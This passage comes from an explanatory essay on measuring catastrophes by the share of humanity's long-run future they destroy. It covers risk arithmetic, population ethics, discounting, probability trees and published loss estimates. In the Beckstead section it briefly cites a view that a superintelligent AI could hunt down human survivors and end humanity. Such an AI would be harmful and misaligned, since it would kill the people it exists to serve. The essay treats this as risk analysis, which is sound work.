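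(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r ≈ 1 / r

With a risk of one in a million per year, humanity can expect to last about a million years, so the future is again worth about 10 million units. The million years is an average. Humanity has only about a 37% chance of surviving that long, but it might also last several times longer.

Now suppose a catastrophe permanently doubles the annual risk of extinction to two in a million. Humanity's expected lifespan falls to 500,000 years, and the expected value of its future falls by half. The catastrophe therefore scores 50%, far more than the 20% diminution. Yet people might never notice the change, because it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction over the first thousand years.

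If the yearly risk rises from r to r′, the fraction of the future lost is 1 − r/r′. A 10% increase in risk removes about 9% of the future, a tenfold increase removes 90%, and an increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 removes 99%. According to *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the EA Forum, the chance of surviving another million years at a yearly risk of one in 10,000 is about 10⁻⁴³.

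The fraction 1 − r/r′ is an approximation for small risks. Doubling a risk of 20% per century cuts the expected future from four centuries to one and a half, a loss of 62.5%, while the fraction gives 50%. It also applies only if the increase in risk is permanent. If the risk rose from one to two in a million per year for a thousand years, then returned to its old level, the loss would be about 0.1%.

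The loss also depends on the other dangers a civilization faces. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises a well-known estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes for leaving out other ways humanity could die out. He divides the total risk into biological and non-biological parts. If biological risk makes up a fifth of the total, doubling it raises the total by 20% and removes about 17% of the expected future. If it makes up only a hundredth, doubling it removes about 1%. The same damage to biosecurity therefore removes much more of the expected future when a civilization faces little risk from other sources.

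Thorstad's argument also applies to the assumed million-year future. The estimate he criticises assumes ten billion people living on Earth for a million years, or 10¹⁶ years of human life. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, his formula gives an expected total of about 4 × 10¹² years, some 2,500 times less. A delay removes a much larger share of a future that short, as in the earlier five-century example.

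A constant risk is the simplest assumption, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by transformative AI in which economic growth increases the danger. In one version of its model, the extinction risk is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the risk rises by the same amount each year. If the yearly risk starts near zero, doubling the speed of this rise shortens the expected future by about 29%, compared with 50% for doubling a constant risk.

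When a catastrophe does several kinds of damage at once, the combined loss can be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Suppose survivors live under a regime that makes every year 20% worse and also doubles the yearly risk of extinction. They keep 80% of the value per year for half the expected time, which leaves 40% of the original value. The loss is 60%, whereas adding 20% and 50% would give 70%. With enough kinds of damage, adding the percentages could give a loss above 100% even if every year were still worth living.

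### What the calculation assumes

Anyone who uses the area under a curve has to assume that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up. They also have to assume that each piece of value belongs to a particular time, so that the total is the sum of the value at each moment.

Ord recognises that these assumptions leave out parts of morality that are unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules and perhaps personal freedoms. A regime might keep its subjects healthy and content while denying them any political rights. If v measures only happiness, the regime's takeover may score close to 0%. People who think freedom is good in itself can include it in v and get a higher score. But no score can represent the objection that nobody may rule without consent, whatever the results.

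The changes in Ord's framework are also idealised. A pure delay, for example, holds back science, industry, institutions and morality by the same number of years. Real survivors might rebuild their factories within a century and their courts within five centuries, or never regain some branch of science. They might have a smaller population, harsher customs and more dangerous weapons at the same time. Ord gives a formula for combining these simple changes, but thinks it is clearer to study each one separately.

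He also concentrates on *marginal* (small) changes and leaves large ones for later work, though many catastrophes would cause large changes. The formulas for fixed and proportional losses still work in those cases because they are exact at any size. The formulas for delays and slow-downs are accurate for large changes only if value is fairly steady near the end of the future, as it is on a plateau but not on a curve that ends in a sharp peak.

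The bigger problem is that large changes could alter the shape of the whole curve that follows. A collapse that cut the population by 99% might lead to a civilization with different technologies and values, whose curve looked nothing like a shifted or flattened version of the original. An analyst could still compare the areas under the two curves, but the simple formulas would no longer help, so the analyst would have to estimate each curve separately.

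### How the score depends on population ethics

People who agree on exactly what would happen may still disagree about the score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that putting a figure on existential loss requires explicit choices about values. One of the most important choices is about *population ethics*, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

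*Population Ethics*, an article on utilitarianism.net, describes several ways to value a population. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing. *Critical-level* views count only the wellbeing above some minimum, so a life must exceed that minimum to make the world better. The *average view* uses average wellbeing. *Variable-value* views resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

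Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, each with a wellbeing of 1. If all goes well, 900 billion more will live, each with a wellbeing of 10. One catastrophe halves the number of future people but leaves their wellbeing at 10. Another leaves the number unchanged but lowers each future person's wellbeing by 20%, to 8. The table shows the loss from each catastrophe as a percentage of the loss from extinction.

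| View | Half as many future people | Every future life 20% worse |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50% | 20% |
| Critical level of 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Average at each time, added up | 0% | 20% |
| Average over everyone who ever lives | 9% | 22% |

On the total view, the smaller population is a much worse result than the lower wellbeing. A critical level of 4 does not change the loss from a smaller population, but it increases the loss from lower wellbeing. A life at 10 counts for 6 and a life at 8 counts for 4, so a third of the value is lost. If wellbeing fell to 3, each life would count for −1 and the loss would be about 117%. Any loss above 100% means the future is worse than extinction.

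The average view has two versions. The one that fits Ord's graph takes the average wellbeing at each time and adds up those averages over the whole future. Halving the population doesn't change this sum, but extinction reduces it to zero.

The other version takes a single average over everyone who ever lives. Ord excludes it because the value of a future life then depends on all the lives before it, so nobody can assign value to each time separately. The scores can still be calculated directly. Without a catastrophe, the average is 9.1. Extinction would reduce it to 1, a drop of 8.1. Making every future life 20% worse reduces it to 7.3, a drop of 1.8, or 22% of the drop from extinction. Halving the future population causes a drop only 9% as large as extinction would, because there are still far more good future lives than past ones.

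These results depend heavily on how much better future lives are than past ones. If future lives had a wellbeing of 2, making them 20% worse would be 40% as bad as extinction. If they were exactly as good as past lives, extinction wouldn't change the average, so the score would require dividing by zero. The philosopher Broome thinks that total and average utilitarianism differ most over extinction, which would be inconceivably bad on the total view but perhaps not very bad on some versions of the average view.

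Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, draw a related distinction between additive views, which add up a separate contribution from each person, and non-additive views. The total and critical-level views are additive. Additive views generally give great weight to large changes in population size, so they tend to support strongly prioritizing humanity's survival over the interests of people alive today.

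The total view can also produce strange scores for damaged futures. Suppose a catastrophe leads to a dystopia with twenty times as many people as the original future, each with a wellbeing of 1 instead of 10. Total wellbeing is twice as high, so by this measure the catastrophe has doubled the value of the future. The philosopher Owen Clifton raises this kind of objection in a paper described by Queen's University. He argues that because a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, the total view can't explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one.

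Person-affecting views cause more trouble for the scale. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* defines them as views on which how much a person's welfare matters depends on when they live or whether they would exist anyway. They typically imply that, other things being equal, nobody is ever required to create extra people. The future lives that extinction prevents may then count for little or nothing, although the deaths of people alive today still matter.

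Lasting damage might still matter a great deal. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that the case for caring most about the long run holds even on person-affecting views, because preventing extinction is not the only way to improve the distant future. If many people will exist in any case, it matters whether they live well.

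This reply faces the *non-identity problem*, which Andreas Mogensen discusses in "Staking our future" (summarised in Southan 2022). A world war or a global dictatorship would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without it. Someone born under the dictatorship by then can't say that it made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have been born. On a narrow person-affecting view, which compares only the same person's welfare in different outcomes, the dictatorship does almost no harm to distant generations. A wider view, which can compare the people who live under the dictatorship with the different people who would have lived in their place, would count most of the damage.

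So moral views can affect which catastrophe ranks as worse, as well as by how much. Someone who accepts a wide person-affecting view might consider a permanent dictatorship a greater loss than painless extinction, while someone who accepts the total view would usually consider extinction the greater loss if life under the dictatorship was still worth living.

People who don't consider early extinction very bad may well think a permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe, but they need a benchmark other than extinction to score it as one. Greaves expects the right benchmark to depend on why they reject the usual one. Some people think extinction might be good on balance because humans cause so much suffering to other animals. For them, Greaves suggests measuring catastrophes against the intrinsic value of human lives alone. A tyranny that made all human lives 20% worse could then score 20% even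 for someone who doubts that humanity's survival is good overall.

### How discounting changes the ranking

All the scores so far give a year in the distant future as much weight as the present one. Economists often *discount* the future, giving later costs and benefits less weight. Ord accepts some reasons for doing so. Money can earn interest, and people who are richer in the future will get less from each extra dollar. But these are reasons to discount money, not v, which already measures value itself.

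*Pure time preference* gives value less weight simply because it comes later. Ord rejects it, as most moral philosophers do. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits, even if they are impatient about their own. Uncertainty about survival can also make later value count for less, so he would model that uncertainty directly, allowing the risk to vary over time and depend on what people do.

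A small rate of pure time preference can change the ranking. At 1% a year, a year five centuries away counts for less than 1% of what it would count for today. If the plateau of 10 units would otherwise begin immediately, a 500-year delay at 1 unit a year loses about 89% of the discounted value, compared with 0.045% without discounting. A permanent 20% diminution that starts now still loses 20%, so the delay is more than four times as bad. The delay is worse at any discount rate above about 0.05% a year.

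Under pure time preference, it makes almost no difference whether humanity lasts for a million years or a million and five hundred, because those last years have almost no weight. Ord thinks this has hidden the importance of the end date in many economic arguments for progress. Advancing progress can look good in such an analysis even if it shortens humanity's future, because the people who lose out live so far away in time.

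For the same reason, discounting removes most of the difference between permanent and temporary damage. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a 20% reduction in value that lasts 10,000 years is practically as bad as one that lasts a million. When the damage begins matters much more. A 20% reduction that begins after 500 years lowers the future's total discounted value by only about 0.1%, however long it lasts.

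Discounting removes nearly all the importance of a permanently higher risk of extinction. Doubling a yearly risk of one in a million halves the undiscounted value of the future but lowers the discounted value by only about 0.01%. Yet discounting doesn't always make people more willing to accept risks to survival. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that in models where AI brings both rapid growth and danger, a higher discount rate also reduces the weight of the growth.

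## How are the chances of recovery and lasting damage combined into one score?

Each score so far is for one specified future, such as a 500-year delay or a ruling class that never falls. Just after a real catastrophe, nobody knows which future will follow. To score the catastrophe, an analyst therefore lists the possible futures, gives each one a probability and a fraction lost, and averages the fractions, weighted by probability.

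### A tree with four branches

Suppose a disaster has just killed a large part of humanity. The table lists four possible outcomes, with invented probabilities and losses.

| What happens next | Probability | Fraction lost | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Damaged course | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Permanent collapse | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Extinction | 1% | 100% | 1% |
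| Total | 100% | | 10% |

On average, the catastrophe removes 10% of the future's value. Half of that loss comes from the damaged course and only a tenth from extinction, because extinction is so unlikely.

Now suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. It then reduces the expected value of the future by 10% of 10%, or 1%, as much as one percentage point of extinction risk would. Counting only the extinction branch would give 0.1 points. Counting all existential catastrophes, with the threshold at a 50% loss, would also include permanent collapse and give 0.5 points.

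The 20% is probably the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how much worse life becomes and on how long it stays worse. If the damaged course removes a fraction x of the future, then

expected loss = 5% + 0.25 × x

If x is 5%, the expected loss is 6.25%, and the damaged course accounts for a fifth of it. If x is 50%, the expected loss is 17.5%, and the damaged course accounts for about 70% of it. This tenfold increase in x raises the total less than threefold because collapse and extinction contribute 5% whatever x is. If the damage makes life 20% worse but lasts for only a tenth of the future, x is 2% and the total is 5.5%.

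The 20% must also be an average over every damaged course, which may be very different from the loss in the most likely course. Suppose four out of five damaged courses lose 5% and the fifth loses 80%. The average is 20%, but someone who pictured a typical case would write down 5% and miss most of the loss.

Counting permanent collapse as a total loss is a simplification too. If the survivors' descendants kept a tenth of the future's value, the total would fall only from 10% to 9.6%.

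### Disasters that kill hundreds of millions

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Beckstead made an argument of this form without putting numbers on the branches. He was defending the Open Philanthropy Project's decision to work on disasters that would probably leave most people alive as well as on those that might kill everyone. The project was a funder then linked to the charity evaluator GiveWell.

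He called a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic, a *level 1 event*. A *level 2 event* is one that ends in human extinction, such as a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. Many people who cared most about the far future thought humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so they concluded that nearly all the effort should go into preventing level 2 events. This amounts to giving the two middle branches of the tree almost no weight.

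Beckstead disagreed for two reasons. He thought a level 1 event was far more likely than a level 2 event for pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and geoengineering. He also thought there was some chance that civilization would not fully recover from a level 1 event, although he guessed that recovery was significantly more likely than not. He multiplied the likelihood of a level 1 event by the chance of incomplete recovery, and guessed that the total risks to humanity's future from the two levels were "in the same rough ballpark".

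Level 1 events can matter as much as level 2 events even if the prospects for recovery are fairly good. If level 1 events are ten times as likely, the two levels are equally important when a level 1 event removes 10% of the future on average, as in the tree. If they are a hundred times as likely, an average loss of 1% is enough.

Beckstead's main reason for doubting recovery was how little we know about it. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries is unprecedented, scholars don't agree on what caused it, and no disaster of this size has struck since it began. He compared humanity to someone growing their first redwood sapling, who can't be confident that cutting off 40% of its branches would make no difference to the full-grown tree.

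He also described some ways a disaster might do lasting harm, which lead to different branches of the tree. Survivors might lose the institutions that support science and never develop important technologies. During a long stall in progress, another catastrophe might kill the remaining survivors, or an authoritarian regime might take power and later use advanced technology to keep it. Jim Terry, in a comment on the post, added that one disaster could directly provoke a worse one, for example if a biological attack pushed another country to develop more powerful bioweapons. The extinction branch has to include these delayed extinctions as well as any during the disaster itself.

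A disaster could also improve the long-run future, for example by frightening people into preparing for worse ones. Beckstead doubted that such benefits would outweigh the harm. People often cite the 1918 flu as a reason to prepare for pandemics, but it did much less to make them wary of nuclear weapons. The tree can include such benefits as a branch with a negative loss. If 10 of the 70 percentage points for full recovery went instead to a future 10% better than the one expected without the disaster, the expected loss would fall from 10% to 9%.

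The post gives no estimate of the chance that civilization fails to recover, so readers can't check the judgement "the same rough ballpark" by redoing a calculation. The post also measures risk by the chance of failing to reach a substantial fraction of humanity's potential, so a permanent loss of a few percent would not count. Including such losses would probably strengthen the case for working on level 1 events, which seem much more likely to cause them.

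Beckstead made an exception for advanced AI, which he thought might be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser catastrophe. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people in bunkers could survive most disasters but that a superintelligent machine could seek them out.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the GiveWell post, thought that in the case of AI the word "extinction" hid an important difference between the end of humanity and the end of technological civilization. An AI catastrophe seemed to him much more likely to cause the first than the second. Most of the long-run loss would then come from an AI civilization that was much less valuable than the alternatives, or that also failed to survive. Because an AI civilization could outlast humanity, the catastrophe's score would depend on what that civilization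 was like.

### Total importance and importance at the margin

Shulman agreed that the total harm from level 1 events is often similar to that from level 2 events of the same kind. But he pointed out that the next dollar might do more good against one than the other. Suppose level 1 and level 2 pandemics each take one percentage point off the expected value of the future. If a million dollars would remove a thousandth of the first risk or a hundredth of the second, spending it on the second would do ten times as much good.

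He expected level 2 events to offer the better opportunities, because governments and other institutions mostly give extinction no extra weight for its long-run effect. For example, scientists had written very little about nuclear winter or the most extreme possibilities for climate change.

Beckstead replied that the two levels seemed about equally neglected. Engineered pandemics get little attention whether they would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. Shulman's point seemed most convincing to him for shelters that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe that would otherwise cause extinction, but in earlier research he had found limited room for further work on them. Shulman accepted that neglect is only one of several factors.

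Neither of them disputed the distinction itself. Choosing between projects requires estimating both the size of a risk and how much each project would change the probabilities and the losses.

### Two ways for an action to improve the future

An action can make an existential catastrophe less likely, or it can improve the futures in which none occurs. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi separate these two effects with a formula:

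ΔEV = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

- ΔEV is the gain in expected value from taking an action, x, instead of the baseline, b. In the baseline, the person simply wastes the time or money.
- Px is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and Pb is the same probability in the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person takes the action and no existential catastrophe occurs, and Kb is the same value in the baseline.

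They call the first term the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. If an existential catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the future is worth Px × Kx with the action and Pb × Kb without it. The formula is the difference between these two values. Adding and subtracting Px × Kb splits that difference into the two terms.

The terms can change in opposite directions. In the case called "Strong World Government", the world government that prevents bioterrorism removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable. If a safe and free future is worth 100, Pb is 0.99, Kb is 100, Px is 1 and Kx is 95.

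existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1

trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The net effect is −4, the same loss as in the earlier comparison. The government would break even if the risk it removed were 5%, since the future would then be worth 95 either way. Under Bostrom's Maxipok, the rule of thumb to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, only the first term counts, so the government is the better choice even at a risk of 1%. Ignoring the second term would do little harm if Dichotomy were true, because almost every future would then be either nearly worthless or close to one very high value, and the second term would be tiny.

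Many actions have both effects. In the tree, halving the chance of the catastrophe from 10% to 5% raises the expected value of the future from 99 to 99.5. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a 50% loss, about 0.25 of that gain is existential impact, from a lower chance of collapse or extinction. The other 0.25 is trajectory impact, from a lower chance of a damaged course, so counting only existential impact would miss about half the benefit.

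The formula has a weakness when existential catastrophes leave something of value. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship under which the future is worth 40, and a 90% chance of a future worth 100. The expected value is 94, so an action that rules out the dictatorship is worth 6.

If an existential catastrophe has to remove at least 90% of the future, the dictatorship does not qualify. Pb and Px are both 1, Kb is 94 and Kx is 100, so the action has no existential impact and a trajectory impact of 6, which is the right total. If the threshold is 50%, the dictatorship qualifies. Pb is then 0.9 and Kb is 100, which gives an existential impact of 10 and no trajectory impact. Lowering the threshold changes the kind of impact and also makes the total too high by 4, because the formula assigns no value to life under the dictatorship.

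MacAskill and Assadi partly avoid this problem by measuring value relative to a world where catastrophe is certain. In the example, a free future would then be worth 60 more than the dictatorship, and the action would again be worth 6. But this works only if all existential catastrophes are equally bad. It also gives no credit for making a catastrophe less severe, for example by helping people keep some freedoms under the dictatorship. A third term can cover such cases:

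(1 − Px) × Cx − (1 − Pb) × Cb

Here Cx and Cb are the expected values of the future after an existential catastrophe, with and without the action. In the example, the third term is −0.1 × 40, or −4, which corrects the total from 10 to 6. With this term, the total does not depend on the threshold, although the threshold still affects how much of the total counts as existential impact.

### Published estimates of the loss

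Few researchers have estimated how much of the long-run future would be lost to a catastrophe that civilization survives. One team did so in two papers to compare ways of spending money on the far future.

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares research and planning for resilient foods with research on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms and protein from bacteria that digest natural gas, need little or no sunlight, so they could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. To make the comparison, the team needed to know how much of humanity's potential each disaster would destroy.

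Their organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, sent a survey to 32 researchers on global catastrophic risk. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. Respondents were asked to estimate how much humanity's potential would be reduced by a full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia, and by disasters that suddenly cut the world's food output by 10%. They were to consider extinction, a collapse without recovery, worse human values, and worse values ending up in AGI. Co-author Anders Sandberg also supplied his own figures for a second version of the model.

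A year earlier, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, studied disasters that disable industry, such as extreme solar storms and cyber attacks on power grids. They used a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, after a presentation on the subject. Respondents chose from a set of ranges, and half chose the highest, 10% to 100%. The team recorded all of these answers as 30%, roughly the geometric mean of the range, so even an expected loss of 90% was entered into the model as 30%.

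The table gives the average estimates of long-run value lost, with the 5th and 95th percentiles used in the models.

| Disaster | Survey or poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 42% (1% to 90%) | 7% (5% to 10%) |
| Sudden 10% loss of food output | 13% (0.03% to 40%) | 0.03% (0.001% to 0.1%) |
| Global loss of industry | 16% (3% to 30%) | 7% (5% to 10%) |

The survey average is six times Sandberg's figure for nuclear war and more than 400 times his figure for the 10% food loss. For nuclear war, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had given a figure of 30%, which is closer to the survey average.

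The two sets of estimates also differ on how long-run damage grows with the size of a disaster. The food loss does about a third as much lasting damage as nuclear war in the survey, but less than a two-hundredth as much in Sandberg's estimates. Denkenberger and colleagues note that Sandberg's figures would make sense if lasting damage rises much faster than immediate damage.

This disagreement affects which disasters matter most. Multiplying each average loss by the average yearly probability in the same model gives a rough expected loss per year. In the survey version, nuclear war has a probability of about 0.6% a year and lowers the future's expected value by about 0.25% a year. The 10% food losses have a probability of about 3% a year and lower it by about 0.4%, so the milder disasters are the larger problem. With Sandberg's figures, nuclear war lowers it by about 0.035% a year, well over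 a hundred times as much as the food losses do. Beckstead's argument that less severe disasters can matter as much because they are more frequent therefore extends to these smaller shocks only on the survey's numbers.

The invented tree gives an average loss of 10%. Sandberg's 7% for nuclear war would fit the tree if the damaged course removed 8% of the future instead of 20%. The survey's 42% would fit only if the damaged course were worse than extinction, because the tree's 70% chance of full recovery limits the expected loss to 30% even if every other future is worth nothing. Anyone who accepts the 42% and thinks that no outcome is worse than extinction must put the chance of full recovery at 58% or less.

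The industry estimates also have problems. Nobody polled the audience about a 10% loss of industry, so Denkenberger and colleagues used the 13% from the food survey. As a result, losing a tenth of industry appears almost as damaging as losing all of it, for which the estimate is 16%. But the two figures come from different groups answering different kinds of question, and the poll's method kept the 16% low. The paper also gives Sandberg's average for a 10% loss of industry as 0.4%, although the range it lists for him, 0.001% to 0.1%, would imply about 0.03%.

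### What the models concluded, and what reviewers thought

To turn these losses into a comparison with AGI safety, the team ran each model thousands of times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. In the survey version of the food model, the next dollar spent on resilient foods did more for the far future than an extra dollar spent on AGI safety in about 98% of runs. The last dollar of a $100 million programme did more in about 84% of runs. With Sandberg's inputs, the figures were 99% and 93%.

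Resilient foods did well even with his much lower estimates of the damage, partly because so little money had gone into them. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that less than $1 million had been spent so far, and they assumed that each further dollar does less good than the last. They compared resilient foods at that level of funding with AGI safety research after $3 billion of spending. The AI half of the model also relied on guesses from the early 2020s, such as an average estimate that doubling all work on AGI safety would prevent only another 3% of the bad outcomes.

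The industry model was less consistent. For the last dollar of the proposed budget, preparing for a loss of industry was 20 times as cost-effective as AGI safety with the poll's figures, but a twentieth as cost-effective with Sandberg's.

The percentages cover only the uncertainty that the team built into the models. The team said there was greater uncertainty about how to predict the far future at all. They also listed likely biases in the survey, including a question whose wording presupposed that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential.

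Bates, Hanea and Janzwood (2023) evaluated the food paper for *The Unjournal*, which organises public reviews of research. Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40 out of 100 overall, while Hanea gave it 80 and Janzwood 65. Bates thought the paper made an important case for treating fragile food supplies as a source of existential risk, but he had little confidence in its numbers.

He argued that eight answers were too few, and that the team should have tested the result without the answers from its own members and colleagues. The lowest of eight answers is closer to the 13th percentile than the 5th. Sandberg's version was in effect another survey with a single respondent, so its agreement with the first survey was weak evidence that the conclusion was robust. The team replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey figures when he chose his own.

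Bates also objected to using AGI safety as the comparison and wanted resilient foods compared with doing nothing. If the model understated the value of AI safety work, even a mediocre food project would look excellent by comparison. He found it implausible that $86 million of research could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, and he criticised the paper for not testing any discount rate above zero. The team accepted that its cost estimate was probably too low and that discounting deserved further work. Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods based on this paper alone.

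Hanea, who specialises in expert judgement, asked how the team knew the model's structure was sound, since they had varied only its inputs. An earlier version shows why the structure matters. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), the model at first counted only civilizations that collapsed and never recovered. The revised version added the chance that a disaster would make totalitarianism more likely or put worse values into AGI. This and several other changes made resilient foods look about ten times better relative to AI safety.

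The survey did not ask how much each of these routes contributed. A respondent who answered 10% might have meant a one-in-ten chance of extinction with full recovery otherwise, or a certainty that every later year would be 10% worse. Both meanings give the same score, but stored food and shelters would do more to reduce the first kind of loss, and protecting institutions would do more to reduce the second.

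## Would civilization recover from a collapse?

In the invented tree, full recovery had a probability of 70%. Whether that figure is reasonable depends on what has to recover. A population can grow back while its factories stay in ruins, and people can restart old factories without restarting the research that used to improve them. Even after population, farming, industry and science have returned, laws and customs may be worse than they would have been without the disaster. Optimists have good arguments about survival and population, fairly good ones about farming, and weaker ones about industry and science. They say very little about how society would develop.

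Writers are often unclear about which kind of recovery they mean. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that "recovery" has no standard definition and proposes one based on technology. Under this definition, a civilization has recovered once it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. The harsher future, with its hereditary ruling class, would meet this definition as easily as the delayed one.

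### How few people could start again?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She defines a collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government failing at once for more than six months. She worked through three cases.

- A pandemic kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure and the climate intact. About four billion people survive, and she considers extinction exceedingly unlikely.
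- A nuclear war kills 90%, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. Famine and fighting then reduce the 800 million survivors to somewhere between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. She considers extinction very unlikely.
- A war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% and leaves 800,000 people. She considers extinction fairly unlikely.

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the first blow leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people.

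Rodriguez's main reason is that survivors would be scattered. If n groups each die out with probability p, and their fates are independent, everyone dies with probability pⁿ. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the chance of extinction is 45%. But Rodriguez thinks 90% is the most anyone should assume for groups that large, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

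Her estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent, and she acknowledges that her sums understate the risk if their fates are linked. For example, if there were also a 1% chance of a danger that kills every group, such as a pathogen that reaches all of them, extinction in the case with 800 groups would be more than thirty times as likely, at just over 1%.

Survivors would also have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, when they could live on leftover food, fuel and medicine while learning to farm or fish. The fewer people survived, the longer these stocks would last, although food would eventually spoil. Many survivors would already know how to farm, since between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming today.

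Commenters on her post disagreed about the pandemic case. One thought she was too pessimistic, because farming and energy make up only about 15% of the world economy and much of that goes to luxuries. This commenter argued that half the population could keep the better half of the farms and power plants running. Another replied that workers might stay home for fear of infection, and that soldiers could not realistically replace them.

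If enough people survive, their descendants can restore the population surprisingly quickly. The interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) includes estimates of this recovery.

| Share of people killed | Population growth per year | Years to regain today's population |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2%, the record rate of the 1960s | About 100 |
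| 90% | 1%, her figure for farming societies | About 240 |
| 99.999% | 1% | About 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 0.1%, her figure for hunter-gatherers | About 7,000 |

By the same arithmetic, the survivors of Parfit's 99% war would need about 460 years of 1% annual growth to regain the prewar population, close to the five centuries of the delayed future.

However, 1% a year is fast for a farming society. The world's population grew from perhaps 10 million in 8000 BC to about 80 million in 2500 BC, or roughly 0.04% a year. At that rate, recovery from the 99% war would take about 12,000 years. Survivors might do much better than early farmers because they would have better crops and plenty of empty farmland. But even losing 12,000 years at today's level of value would remove only about 1% of the million-year future used earlier, assuming a fixed end date. Slow population growth is therefore unlikely to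 be the main source of lasting damage.

### Farming began many times, but industry began once

People invented agriculture independently at least five times, which suggests that they tend to take it up when conditions allow. Baum and colleagues point out that those conditions may be rare. Humans have had roughly their present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, a span that includes three warm periods between ice ages. They developed farming only in the current one, which has had an unusually stable climate. If only one warm period in three is suitable, survivors who lost agriculture and did not redevelop it in this one might wait a very long time for another suitable period. The team warns that three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

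Survivors would have large advantages over the first farmers. They would remember that farming works, and they could look for books about it and crops improved over thousands of years. Grain is especially useful because people can store, transport and tax it, which helps states form. But modern farming has damaged soils and used up much of the easily mined phosphorus for fertiliser. Greenhouse gases could extend the current warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, but a hotter climate might be harder to farm in.

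Baum and colleagues sketched the probabilities as curves without numbers. The curves show a substantial chance that survivors never lose agriculture, and a much smaller chance that they lose it permanently. Some of the later recoveries come only after further ice ages, and warm periods return about every 100,000 years. In the million-year example, a wait that long at today's level of value would remove 9% of the future's value, again assuming a fixed end date. The wait would also last for a tenth of the future, which is Ord's suggested cut-off for a lasting change, so a civilization could regain everything and still have suffered lasting damage.

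They are much less confident about industry. If survivors lose it, the sketch makes permanent loss about as likely as recovery. Industry followed agriculture within a few thousand years, which may be encouraging, but it began only once, in Britain. China, Greece, India and Rome had advanced farming societies with large trading networks but never industrialised independently. One case is weak evidence in either direction, because British industry spread so fast that other countries had little time to invent it themselves.

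Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain. According to Baum and colleagues, Allen emphasises expensive labour combined with cheap energy and capital, which made it profitable to invent machines. Mokyr emphasises the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution, and Crafts thinks both explanations may be right. The more of these conditions industrialisation required at once, the less likely it is to happen again after a collapse.

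For the GiveWell post, Beckstead asked historians and economists whether industrialisation had to happen. David Christian thought its most general features, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. He pointed out that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact for most of history but developed along similar lines, at different speeds. He warned that most historians are suspicious of such claims.

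Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe. People in this culture ran experiments, questioned authority, looked for general laws of nature and tried to put their discoveries to practical use. He argued that without it, no other country would ever have developed digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

Christian's comparison is more convincing for farming and cities than for industry. None of the other three regions industrialised on its own, so their similar early development doesn't show that they would have. But even if Mokyr is right about the first industrial revolution, a second might be easier, because survivors would already know that engines and antibiotics are possible and would have examples to study. It is unclear whether examples and books could replace the culture that produced them.

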